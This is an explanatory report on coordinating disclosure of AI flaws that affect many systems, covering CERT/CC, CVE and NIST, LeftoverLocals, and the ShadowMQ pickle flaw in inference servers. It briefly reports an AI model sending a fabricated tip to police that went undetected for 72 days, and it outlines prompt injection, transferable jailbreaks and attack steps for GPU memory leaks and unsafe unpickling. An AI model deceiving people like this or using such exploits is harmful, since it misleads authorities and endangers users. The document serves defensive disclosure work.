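# Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws that affect many systems, and the role of NIST

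## Why one flaw can affect many AI systems, and who handles reports of it

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw in a computer system first to the people who can fix it, and to the public only after an agreed time. Software companies and security researchers have worked this way for about thirty years. A case usually involves one researcher, one product and one company that can fix it. AI products often don't fit this pattern because they share code, models, protocols, chips and similar training methods. A flaw found in one company's chatbot may therefore exist in several others. Someone then has to identify the other companies, warn them, and keep the flaw confidential until they have had time to act.

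The researcher who finds a flaw usually coordinates its disclosure. A few organizations can take over this work, the main one being the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the database where many of the results end up, but it does not take over coordination.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

"Flaw" is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form for AI, uses it for conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives an example. A developer claims that its model treats demographic groups alike, and an independent auditor confirms it. Later, someone shows that the model is biased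 against a group the auditor never examined. Although no one has attacked the system, the people in that group need to know about the bias, and the developer deserves a chance to fix it.

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has documented for the model. Anyone can then check a report against that document, but a vague document seems to give the developer an easy defence. The definition in *FLARE-AI* removes that defence by also counting implied policies, though this creates more argument about what a developer implied.

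A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a system's security. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some junk messages, and Cattell and colleagues point out that even thousands of misses may require only new training data. But a simple method for getting any message past the filter is a vulnerability, because an attacker can use it repeatedly.

On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder relays Anthropic's account that the tip went undetected for 72 days. In cybersecurity, an incident has traditionally meant an event that targets a computer system, but here the AI system was the source. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that NIST and two other US agencies coined the term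 "SI control incident" for such cases in October 2026.

AI tools now find many bugs in browsers, operating systems and other ordinary software, and the software's maker fixes them as it would any other bug. Much of the infrastructure that governments and companies built in 2026 handles bugs of this kind. A flaw in an AI system itself, by contrast, may have no patch, no version number and no single owner.

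### How the same flaw gets into many systems

A flaw is transferable if several providers' systems have it in the same or nearly the same form. How it got there largely determines who can fix it and whether anyone can list those affected.

The most familiar way for one flaw to reach many AI systems is through shared code. AI companies build on the same free libraries, and Cattell and colleagues mention published vulnerabilities in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, which programmers use for numerical work and for building models. A library's maintainers can fix a flaw once, but everyone who uses the library then has to install the new version. Companies that keep a record of their components can quickly tell whether they use it. Flaws in copied code are harder to deal with. A programmer who pastes a few dozen lines from another project also copies any flaw in them, and may not record where they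 came from. The original maintainers then cannot know who has the flaw, and their fix does not reach the copy. Finding the copies requires searching published source code, which misses any in code that companies keep private.

Many products can also use the same model. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which people use through a website, through an API (an interface for other companies' programs) and inside products such as the programming tool Cursor. While the developer hosts the model, it can change the model for everyone at once. It knows its direct customers, but not necessarily their customers. But when a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), each operator runs its own copy, which the developer can neither change nor count. Some operators will have fine-tuned their copies (trained them further for their own purposes),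 which may or may not have removed the flaw.

When many systems share a protocol, the agreed rules by which programs communicate, the flaw may be in the protocol itself. The body that maintains the specification can correct it, but every company that built software to the old version must then update that software. Until then, each company can say with some justification that its product works as specified. Connectors that firms write for internal use are also harder to find than public implementations. Changing both the specification and the software takes time, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists the need to change an established standard among the reasons for moving a publication date.

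Flaws that spread through shared hardware are probably the easiest to trace. Few companies design the processors that run AI, and each knows which of its chips contain a given design and who its large buyers are. Repair is harder, because although the manufacturer can sometimes send out new code for the chip, operating system makers and cloud companies have to install it or write a workaround, and rival manufacturers may have made the same design choice.

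The remaining way for systems to share a flaw involves no copying. Developers train their models on similar text and use similar methods to make them refuse harmful requests, so the models can end up with similar weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues call these "universal flaws" and cite 2023 work by Zou and colleagues on attacks that carry over from one model to another. Each developer has to fix such a flaw separately, by retraining its own model or putting a filter around it. An inventory of components doesn't show which systems are affected, because they may have no component in common. The only way to find out is to try the attack on every system. The result may be a success rate rather than a clear yes or no, and it may be out of date after the system's next update.

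### One product, five layers

Suppose a furniture shop has a chat assistant on its website that answers questions about deliveries and can pay refunds. A small software company sells the assistant to this shop and many others, and rents the model it runs on from a hosting company.

| Layer | What it does for the shop | A flaw it might have | Who would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Shows the chat window and keeps each customer's orders apart | One customer can see another's order | The software company, then every shop that uses its assistant |
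| Agent tools | Let the model look up orders and pay refunds | A sentence in a customer's message triggers a refund that nobody approved | Whoever wrote the tool, its other users, and the protocol's maintainers if the specification invites the mistake |
| Inference server | Runs the model and answers requests to it | An attacker on the network can run code on the machine | The server's maintainers, projects that copied their code, and companies that run the server |
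| Model | Writes the replies and decides when to use a tool | A certain phrasing makes it ignore the shop's instructions | The developer, operators of modified copies, and rival developers whose models may react alike |
| Chip | Does the calculations | One program can read another's memory | The manufacturer, makers of operating systems, cloud companies, and perhaps rival manufacturers |

A researcher sees only the chat window, so if a stranger's address appears in a reply, the cause could lie in almost any of these layers. The researcher would most likely report it to the shop, which can't repair any of them and may not know who supplies the model. Even a report that reaches the model's developer may be of little use. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most of the twelve reporting systems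 in the survey collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted contracts to specify who notifies whom after an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report also stresses keeping detailed records of models, agents and third-party dependencies. A company with such records could check whether it runs a faulty inference server, but it could not learn from them whether its model shares a weakness with a competitor's.

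### Disclosure between one reporter and one vendor

In the simple case, the reporter writes privately to the vendor, meaning whoever makes or supplies the product. The vendor checks the report and releases a fix, and one or both publish an account of the flaw. Reporters usually set a deadline. Under the model policy of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project has 21 days to respond to the private report. If it responds in time, publication follows 90 days after the report, or sooner if a fix comes out first.

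The deadline exists because a vendor could otherwise leave a report unaddressed indefinitely. Longpre and colleagues cite 2010 research by Arora and colleagues that found disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches, which suggests that deadlines work. The drawback is that if the vendor misses the date, attackers learn of the flaw while users are still exposed. When a vendor does not respond, some reporters give notice and then publish, and others ask CERT/CC to help them reach the vendor, as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains.

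Two international standards describe how vendors should handle reports of flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between, when the vendor's staff verify the report, look for the cause, and develop and release a remedy. The current editions date from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were in wide use, and they suit products that have versions and patches.

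Hosted AI services fit that picture badly. Cattell and colleagues observe that users cannot see which version of a model they are using, and that nobody outside the provider can reproduce a problem once the model has changed. A more serious difficulty for transferable flaws is that the process ends with the vendor who received the report. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Anyone who wants to notify all the developers has to fill in a separate form for each.

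### What CERT/CC does

CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, coordinates the disclosure of flaws. When a researcher asks for help by filing a report, CERT/CC tries to verify it and then decides whether to take the case. If it does, it looks for the parties concerned, informs them and sets a publication date. CERT/CC warns that it may turn down valid reports because the flaw is minor or because it lacks the time or staff, so a researcher with a valid finding may have to handle disclosure without its help.

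If CERT/CC accepts a case, it publishes the vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. That is half the time OpenSSF allows. In its advice to vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them and says it will negotiate. It may publish earlier if there is significant evidence that attackers are already using the vulnerability.

The parties work together on CERT/CC's *VINCE* (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a web platform for cases that involve many vendors. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, the reporter fills in a form and gets a report number by email. The report stays "pending" while the coordinators ask questions. Once they open a case, they add vendors to it. Each vendor receives an email and can join a discussion with the reporter and the other vendors. Vendors mark themselves as affected,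 unaffected or unknown, and can add a statement, which the coordinators must approve. Everyone in the case can see the expected publication date. Shortly before publication, the coordinators usually share a draft of the public notice, called a vulnerability note, and take comments.

Adding the affected vendors to one shared case saves the reporter from contacting each one separately and lets the vendors compare findings. However, the coordinators have to know which vendors to add. A vendor that believes it belongs in a case can ask for access, but the request must include the case's tracking number, so the vendor must already have heard of the case from someone inside. This is an obstacle when the flaw comes from copied code or similar training, because no list of affected vendors exists. Searching for other affected vendors also requires more care during an embargo, the period in which the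 informed parties keep the flaw secret.

### CVE, NVD and CISA

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public list that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier, so that everyone knows which one is meant. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit organisation, has managed it since 1999. MITRE issues some identifiers itself, and other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, issue them within their own fields. Cattell and colleagues give the example of the Apache Software Foundation, which handles vulnerabilities in its own open-source projects, with appeals going to MITRE.

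The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds details that administrators need to CVE records, including product names, the type of weakness and a severity score. This is called enrichment. Neither CVE nor NVD provides early warning, because their entries come after publication. In CERT/CC's sequence for vendors, publication is step nine, the CVE record is step ten and the NVD entry is step eleven.

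Both systems are designed for named products with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. They have no place for a biased model, and CVE identifiers for hosted services were rare when Cattell and colleagues wrote in 2024. Even clear attacks on models have been handled inconsistently. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, and CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, but the finding never received a CVE identifier.

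CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sponsors VINCE, according to CERT/CC. It also has a form for organisations to report security incidents, especially those affecting government and critical infrastructure. A researcher who has found a way to make a chatbot leak data, but has seen nobody use it, would report it to CERT/CC, while a power company whose chatbot has already leaked data would report that to CISA.

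### What NIST is

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has a role in disclosure that is limited to writing guidance and maintaining a database. It works with industry and others to develop voluntary standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks for AI, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. It is not a regulator and cannot order a company to fix a flaw. Unlike CERT/CC, it does not coordinate cases.

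The NIST centre that deals with advanced AI has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced plans to reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's language (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order leaves earlier documents as they are, so older publications still carry the older name. According to Mondaq, it does not change which technologies federal law covers.

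NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include helping with voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and testing what AI systems can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. CAISSI also looks for security vulnerabilities in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. Its place in the government may be changing. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials.

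The centre does receive some reports. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the voluntary practices of October 2026 ask companies to share information with CAISSI and the National Security Agency when an AI agent has acted outside its instructions or nearly done so, but companies must still report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where the law requires it. Sending CAISSI such a report informs the government, but not the other companies whose systems might do the same.

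## Processor flaws: how disclosure to many companies works

When a processor has a flaw, someone has to decide which computer makers, cloud companies and operating system developers to warn early. After Google's researchers found Meltdown and Spectre in 2017, Google and the chip makers made that decision among themselves. US officials later complained that nobody had warned the government. In 2023, the security firm that found LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips that can expose a language model's replies, asked CERT/CC to coordinate the disclosure.

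### Spectre and Meltdown

A computer normally prevents programs from accessing each other's memory. Modern processors save time by starting work before they know whether a program needs it, and this early work leaves traces that a malicious program can use to get around this protection. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could read data such as passwords, photos, documents and emails. Researchers at several universities and companies found the flaws independently of Google.

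Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017 and gave them 90 days, according to Google's parent company in MacRumors (2018). The fixes took longer. Intel (2018) wrote in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Project Zero extended the period to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on the fixes. Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs from Government Officials* mentions an intermediate date of 3 January.

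Companies learned about the flaws in stages. A core group developed the fixes. When these were far enough along, Intel told certain customers, including computer manufacturers and cloud companies, only what they needed to know to install the fixes. These customers had to keep the information confidential until 9 January. Intel had to involve them because it mostly sells components and relies on its customers to get updates to users. Its letter doesn't name the customers it chose. The remaining cloud companies, presumably most of the smaller ones, had no time to prepare.

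Intel meant to brief governments shortly before the planned disclosure date, but CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, learned of the flaws on 3 January along with everyone else. None of the companies that answered Congress had told either body beforehand, SecurityWeek reports. Google had left the decision whether to tell them to the chip makers, which Wccftech, citing Reuters, describes as Google's standard practice. Intel had already warned some Chinese technology firms as customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*.

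Preparations for the fixes alerted some outsiders to the flaws before the press reported them, although Intel's letter describes the early disclosure as a leak. According to SecurityWeek, experts noticed that Microsoft and Linux developers were working on patches for serious processor flaws. Linux developers do much of their work in public, so an embargo there partly depends on outsiders not realising why a change matters. The Register, a technology news site, broke the story on 2 January, and full disclosure followed on 3 January, six days early.

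Three weeks later, the House committee wrote to Apple, AMD, Amazon, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft to ask why they had imposed an embargo and whether they had notified the proper authorities, according to eWeek. ITPro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports that current and former US officials worried that the flaws had implications for national security. Intel replied that it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws. It also argued that telling more companies would not have produced the fixes sooner and would have made a leak more likely.

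The committee also asked whether Intel had analysed how the embargo might affect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies. Intel described its technical study of the flaws and said industrial control systems were probably at low risk because they rarely run unfamiliar programs. MacRumors reports that Intel did not analyse the effect on critical infrastructure.

Intel's argument is stronger for developing the fixes than for installing them. A small cloud company could not have redesigned a processor, but it could have tested the updates on its own machines and scheduled the restarts. The lack of attacks in 2017 was also a poor guide to the risk in January 2018, when attackers would have the details too. Intel cited CERT/CC's guide among the standards it had followed, but it did not involve CERT/CC, which might have identified other companies that needed to know.

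### LeftoverLocals

AI developers run most of their models on graphics chips, or GPUs. These chips have small, fast memory called local memory, where a program keeps numbers that it uses repeatedly. On some chips nothing reliably clears this memory when a program finishes, so another program can read what is left. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a test that uses two small programs. One repeatedly writes a known number into local memory, and the other repeatedly reads local memory without writing to it first. If the second program reads the known number, the chip has the flaw. An attack program can be shorter than ten lines, but it must run on the same machine as the victim's program.

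To demonstrate the danger, the researchers listened in on a chat with a language model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card. They could read about 5.5 megabytes each time a program ran on the chip, or about 181 megabytes for each question to the model. Their attack had two steps:

1. The attacker collects about 80 megabytes of the model's weights as they pass through local memory. This is enough to recognise which published model the victim is using, and the attacker can then download a complete copy.
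2. The attacker watches for the numbers that enter the model's last layer, where it chooses the next piece of text. They take up only about 4 kilobytes, so all of them fit into local memory. The attacker then does the last calculation on the downloaded copy and obtains the victim's reply, with a few wrong, missing or repeated words.

The demonstration was somewhat easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers replaced one routine in the victim's software with their own version, which makes more typical use of local memory. Cloud companies also rarely let customers share a GPU, and the attack worked on phones only in specific circumstances. AMD rates the flaw as medium severity.

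Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Within three days, CERT/CC had begun contacting vendors and set a preliminary publication date of 11 December, which gave vendors about twice its usual 45 days. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report that same week, and NVIDIA confirmed on 29 September that it was not affected. Trail of Bits also brought in the Khronos Group, which maintains programming standards for GPUs and put the researchers in touch with people at several affected companies. Google, Microsoft and other software companies joined later. On 22 November, after vendors asked for more time, Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024, 130 days after its report. By the firm's count, vendors had 125 days.

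Apple did not reply until 13 January, despite several attempts by CERT/CC to reach it. A day later, Google told Trail of Bits that some chips from Imagination Technologies had the flaw. The researchers had tested an Imagination chip and had not found the flaw, so they learned of a fourth affected manufacturer only two days before publication.

| Chip maker | Were its chips affected? | State of the fixes around publication |
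|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | None from AMD, which was still looking into possible fixes |
| Apple | Yes, on some devices | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked data |
| Qualcomm | Yes, on some devices | A firmware patch for some of them |
| Imagination | Yes, on some chips, according to Google | A fix available to customers since December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No, according to the company | None needed |
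| Arm | No, according to the company | None needed |
| Intel | Tests found no leak, and the company did not reply to the researchers | None needed, as far as anyone knew |

CERT/CC published its vulnerability note on the same day as Trail of Bits and named AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. However, the vendor list in the machine-readable version omits Qualcomm and gives no status for Google. It includes Microsoft's reply that the behaviour was "by design" and that Microsoft had closed the case. A company that checked its suppliers against this list alone would have missed Qualcomm, even after four months of coordination.

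### How far the LeftoverLocals fixes reached

Publication came well before most of the repairs. Google planned to release ChromeOS updates for computers with AMD and Qualcomm chips on the day of publication. When Trail of Bits retested Apple's devices on 10 January, an older iPad Air no longer leaked data, but Apple had not told the researchers which devices it had patched. Qualcomm advised people to install updates as their device makers released them, so phone owners had to wait for both Qualcomm and their phone's manufacturer. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* uses the phrase "supply chain viscosity" in its discussion of mobile devices, which involve so many companies that consistent practices are hard to establish.

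AMD's customers waited longest. AMD began releasing fixes in May 2024, according to *GPU Memory Leaks*, its public bulletin on the flaw. The fixes add an operating mode that stops programs from running side by side on the chip and clears its memory between them. This mode is off until an administrator turns it on, and it can slow the chip down. For the series that includes the card in the demonstration, the bulletin lists a Windows driver dated 5 June 2025, almost 17 months after the flaw became public. As of the bulletin's 18 July 2025 revision, AMD was still targeting October 2025 for Windows drivers for several older series.

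Companies that depended on AMD could do little in the meantime. In December 2023, Keshri (2023) opened *Bug 2252715 (CVE-2023-4969, LeftoverLocals)* in the records of Red Hat, which distributes Linux. In May 2024, the entry still referred to an AMD driver planned for July.

A longer embargo would probably not have solved this. It would have had to last about two years to cover all of AMD's repairs, and the owners of the affected chips would not have known about the flaw during that time. After publication, programmers could at least protect their own software by clearing local memory before each program finished. Trail of Bits concedes that this is hard for many programmers, because the relevant code is often deep inside other people's libraries.

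Fixing one flaw also did not remove the underlying weakness. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* describes a similar flaw, with a 2024 identifier, that leaves data in the chip's larger global memory. Khronos's Vulkan standard already required chip makers to respect an operating system's guarantees that programs can't see each other's memory, but Trail of Bits knew of no common test manufacturers could use to check for such leaks.

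### The steps of a multi-party case

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of the teams that handle such cases, worked with a US government agency on *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The guidelines address complications of disclosure to many companies that the international standards for disclosure between one reporter and one vendor mostly leave out. CERT/CC's guide covers many of the same topics from the coordinator's perspective.

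#### Validate the report

CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that some reports leave out so much that nobody can reproduce the problem. FIRST therefore asks finders for clear documentation and material that vendors can use to verify the claim. Such material was useful in the LeftoverLocals case, where the test programs read unexpected data on Arm's chips, which looked like a leak. Arm's staff examined the test and its results, and concluded that the program was reading data from its own process.

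#### Find the affected companies

FIRST distinguishes upstream vendors, who supply a component, from downstream vendors, who build it into their own products. Peer vendors are at the same level, such as those that wrote separate implementations of the same technology. Peers are easy to overlook, as in FIRST's example of httpoxy, a flaw in a common method by which web servers run programs. People discovered it in 2001 and rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated widely how many implementations had it until an attack appeared in 2016. That investigation led to 14 CVE identifiers.

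A vendor may not know which other vendors use the same technology, or may keep quiet to gain a competitive advantage. A researcher usually can't identify every user of a shared component either, so FIRST suggests that the researcher or the first vendor pass the report to a coordinator. But CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* says that a coordinator is almost certain to miss a downstream vendor or to keep some vendors waiting for others.

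#### Choose whom to tell, and when

Companies that can develop a fix need the most time, and those that only have to install it can be told later. Intel followed this order in 2017. CERT/CC warns that separate messages between parties become hard to manage as the group grows. Seven parties form 21 possible pairs, and fifty form 1,225. A shared case on CERT/CC's VINCE platform avoids most of these separate conversations. FIRST recommends that vendors establish contacts with their suppliers and customers before they need them, and that if several coordinators are involved, they choose one to lead.

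#### Agree on a date

FIRST recommends a reasonable embargo, on a timetable the parties negotiate, unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or that attackers are using it. CERT/CC's default of 45 days and Project Zero's 90 are starting points, and both organisations accepted much longer periods in these two cases. CISA's timetable also depends on whether fixes are available and how long a vendor needs to make them, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. A vendor that finishes early may want to release its fix at once to protect its own customers, but FIRST cautions that this can reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products.

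#### Prepare for a leak

If news of the flaw leaks, FIRST advises vendors to give the repair higher priority, publish a provisional notice with any workaround they have, and ask the finder how much has become public. Vendors can prepare most of this in advance. For cases where many companies are involved and secrecy is hard to maintain, FIRST describes a limited public warning that names the product, the worst possible effect and the place where details will appear, without hinting at how an attack would work. The OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, announced on 28 April 2016 that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May. This gave users five days to find their affected machines and arrange for staff to update them.

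#### Publish together

Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA aims to publish at the same time as the reporter and the vendors. FIRST says vendors should use the same CVE identifier for the same flaw in unmodified code, so that customers can tell whether a fix covers that flaw. But waiting for an identifier can delay protection. OpenSSL's developers fixed one flaw in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that had installed the latest version were protected from it eleven months before those that patched only flaws with a CVE identifier.

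### The cost of telling one more company

Each additional company in an embargo may be able to protect its own customers, but it may also leak the secret. If each party keeps the secret until the agreed date with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* parties keep it with probability *p*ⁿ. In an invented example where *p* is 0.99, the chance of a leak is about 7% with seven parties and about 39% with fifty.

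Independence is doubtful, however, because the parties may share a platform, work on the same patches and hear from the same journalists, so whatever leads one to leak may affect the others too. In the extreme case, where either all of them keep the secret or none does, the probability stays at 0.99 however many there are, and 0.61 would be too pessimistic. But 0.99 may be too optimistic for companies that have never taken part in an embargo. If one of the seven parties has a 0.8 probability of keeping the secret, the figure for the group falls from 0.93 to about 0.75. The formula also ignores the chance that outsiders will work out the secret from patches, as they did with Meltdown and Spectre.

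Leaving a company out also does harm, because that company starts work late. With the same invented numbers, adding an eighth company to a group of seven lowers the chance of keeping the secret by slightly less than one percentage point. Leaving it out therefore makes sense only if a leak would do more than about a hundred times as much harm as its late start. A large cloud company would probably be well worth including, since many customers would be exposed while it caught up, but a reseller that only passes on updates might not be.

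Telling some parties late can reduce the conflict. If the risk of a leak is the same for each company on each day of a 200-day embargo, telling forty companies five days before publication adds about as much risk as telling one company on the first day. In practice the risk is probably higher towards the end, when more people are testing patches, so this comparison understates the risk of late notice. Even so, a few days' notice would have been far more useful to the smaller cloud companies in January 2018 than none.

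A government agency that learns of a flaw might want to use it for spying. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw it knows about or keep it secret. CISA states that reports it receives through its disclosure programme are exempt from this procedure. The exemption removes one reason to keep CISA out of an embargo, though it may not reassure a company that distrusts the government.

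### The July 2026 guidance

On 15 July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and national cybersecurity bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, joint advice for software manufacturers and online service providers. The White House later launched Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse described by Inside Privacy.

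The agencies want each company to publish a policy stating what researchers may test, what they must not do and where to send a report. The company should promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy in good faith. Someone at the company should respond to a report within a set time, such as two or three business days. The company should then fix the flaw, look for others of the same kind, assign a CVE identifier and publish a notice that anyone can read without logging in. The agencies also advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against fixing flaws without disclosing them. An embargo with a fixed end date, like Intel's, is compatible with this advice.

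They leave the length of an embargo to each company's policy and to negotiation with the researcher. But they warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw on their own. They also warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, even by accident.

The agencies recommend using an intermediary, such as CISA or another national response team, when a case involves many companies. An intermediary can act as the main contact for researchers, assess their reports and bring the parties together on a shared platform. The agencies advise companies to check first that the intermediary's rules do not prevent disclosure, for instance through a non-disclosure agreement. Most of the advice concerns a single company and the researchers who report to it. The agencies refer readers to FIRST for more on multi-party cases and do not explain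 how an intermediary should find affected companies that the original report does not name.

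## ShadowMQ: one unsafe piece of code copied between inference servers

In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks, published an account of a vulnerability it had found in six inference servers, the programs that run AI models. Some programmers had copied the unsafe code from another project, a pattern Oligo called ShadowMQ. The fixes came out one project at a time, from October 2024 to June 2025, whereas the LeftoverLocals researchers and the chip makers had worked towards one publication date. Two projects still had no complete fix when Oligo published.

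### How an attacker could take over a server

A large model often runs as several programs, sometimes on several machines, that constantly send each other data. Many inference servers send this data with ZeroMQ, a free messaging library. The sender has to convert its data into bytes, and the receiver has to convert the bytes back. Python, the language used for most AI software, has a built-in tool called pickle that does both.

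Pickle can handle almost any kind of Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding the object along with the data. The receiving program carries out those instructions, and an attacker can include one that runs a command on the machine. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* shows this with a few lines of code that create a file on the receiving computer. An attacker could just as easily install malicious software. Checking the object afterwards doesn't help, because the command runs while pickle is unpacking the data.

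This is harmless as long as only trusted programs can send data. But Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models, accepted data over a network connection without checking who had sent it. It used `recv_pyobj`, a two-line function in pyzmq (the Python version of ZeroMQ) that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore run code on the server. Pyzmq's maintainer told Oligo that the function was only for trusted senders and that Meta seemed to have made an unsafe choice, and later added a warning to the library's documentation.

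An attacker who took over an inference server could steal the model or users' prompts, or move on to other machines in the company. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. It recognised them by the bytes that any program using ZeroMQ sends at the start of a connection, so the figure is not a count of vulnerable AI servers. Oligo says some clearly belonged to inference servers in regular use.

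### How the code spread

After Meta's fix, Oligo looked for the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in other inference servers. It found the clearest evidence of copying in SGLang, an open-source server whose project page lists xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among its adopters. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", which is another open-source server, and it unpacks data in the same unsafe way as the original. Oligo says Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

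Oligo gives no such trail for Meta's or NVIDIA's code. It calls the patterns nearly identical, but programmers who had read the same examples could have written them independently. Oligo also notes that documentation rarely warned about `recv_pyobj` and that coding tools such as ChatGPT repeat common examples, whether or not they are safe. ShadowMQ probably arose partly from copied code and partly from programmers making the same mistake independently.

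A search for further cases may find copied files through a shared comment or long stretches of matching text, but the same mistake can also look different in each project. According to OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, vLLM applied pickle directly to data from the network. A search for `recv_pyobj` alone could miss that code.

### The order of the fixes

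| Date | Project | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Llama Stack | Oligo reported the vulnerability to Meta |
| 10 October 2024 | Llama Stack | Meta released a version that uses JSON, a format that carries only data |
| 23 October 2024 | Llama Stack | Meta published the CVE record |
| 29 April 2025 | NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA announced an update, two days before the CVE record |
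| 6 May 2025 | vLLM | The maintainers published an advisory and a CVE record |
| June 2025 | Modular Max Server | Modular replaced pickle with msgpack, a safer format |
| November 2025 | All six | Oligo described the whole pattern, with Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve unpatched and SGLang incompletely fixed |

Oligo dates NVIDIA's fix to May, but NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) came out at the end of April. NVIDIA added a check that the sender holds a secret key. Unlike Meta's change, this does not make the unpacking itself safe if an attacker gets the key. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* describes another case of unsafe unpacking, in a different part of TensorRT-LLM, that the update did not fix.

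The larger discrepancy is over whether vLLM fixed the vulnerability. Oligo writes that it did, by making a newer, safe engine the default. According to MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), the old engine had already been off by default since version 0.8.0, and the maintainers decided not to repair it because the change would have been too invasive. They advised anyone still using it across several machines to keep those machines on a secure network. vLLM's advisory (2025) lists version 0.10.0 as patched but still includes the decision not to fix the problem.

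vLLM was also harder to attack than Llama Stack. The vulnerable machines connected to a main machine and unpacked what it sent, so an attacker first had to take over the main machine or redirect its traffic. The maintainers did not expect many users to use this setup.

Modular's flaw was narrower still, affecting only servers with an experimental option switched on, according to the CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. MITRE published that record on 18 November 2025, about five months after the fix. Until then, users who had not updated could not have learned from a CVE entry that they should.

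### SGLang and Sarathi-Serve since then

CERT/CC published four notes on SGLang between March and July 2026, covering thirteen vulnerabilities. Orca Security, another security company, found the first three vulnerabilities while auditing software that runs language models, and coordinated their disclosure through CERT/CC. Two of them allowed anyone who could reach a ZeroMQ connection to run code by sending pickled data, if the operator had switched on certain features. CERT/CC published its note on these three on 12 March and revised it on 7 April to add that version 0.5.10 addresses them.

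Another team, Antiproof, independently found one of the flaws and reported it to SGLang's maintainers on 10 March, the day before Orca published its article.

CERT/CC told the maintainers about the next group of vulnerabilities on 2 April, and they did not respond. It published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) on 18 May, 46 days later, when there was still no patch. One of these vulnerabilities was in another connection that unpickled whatever it received.

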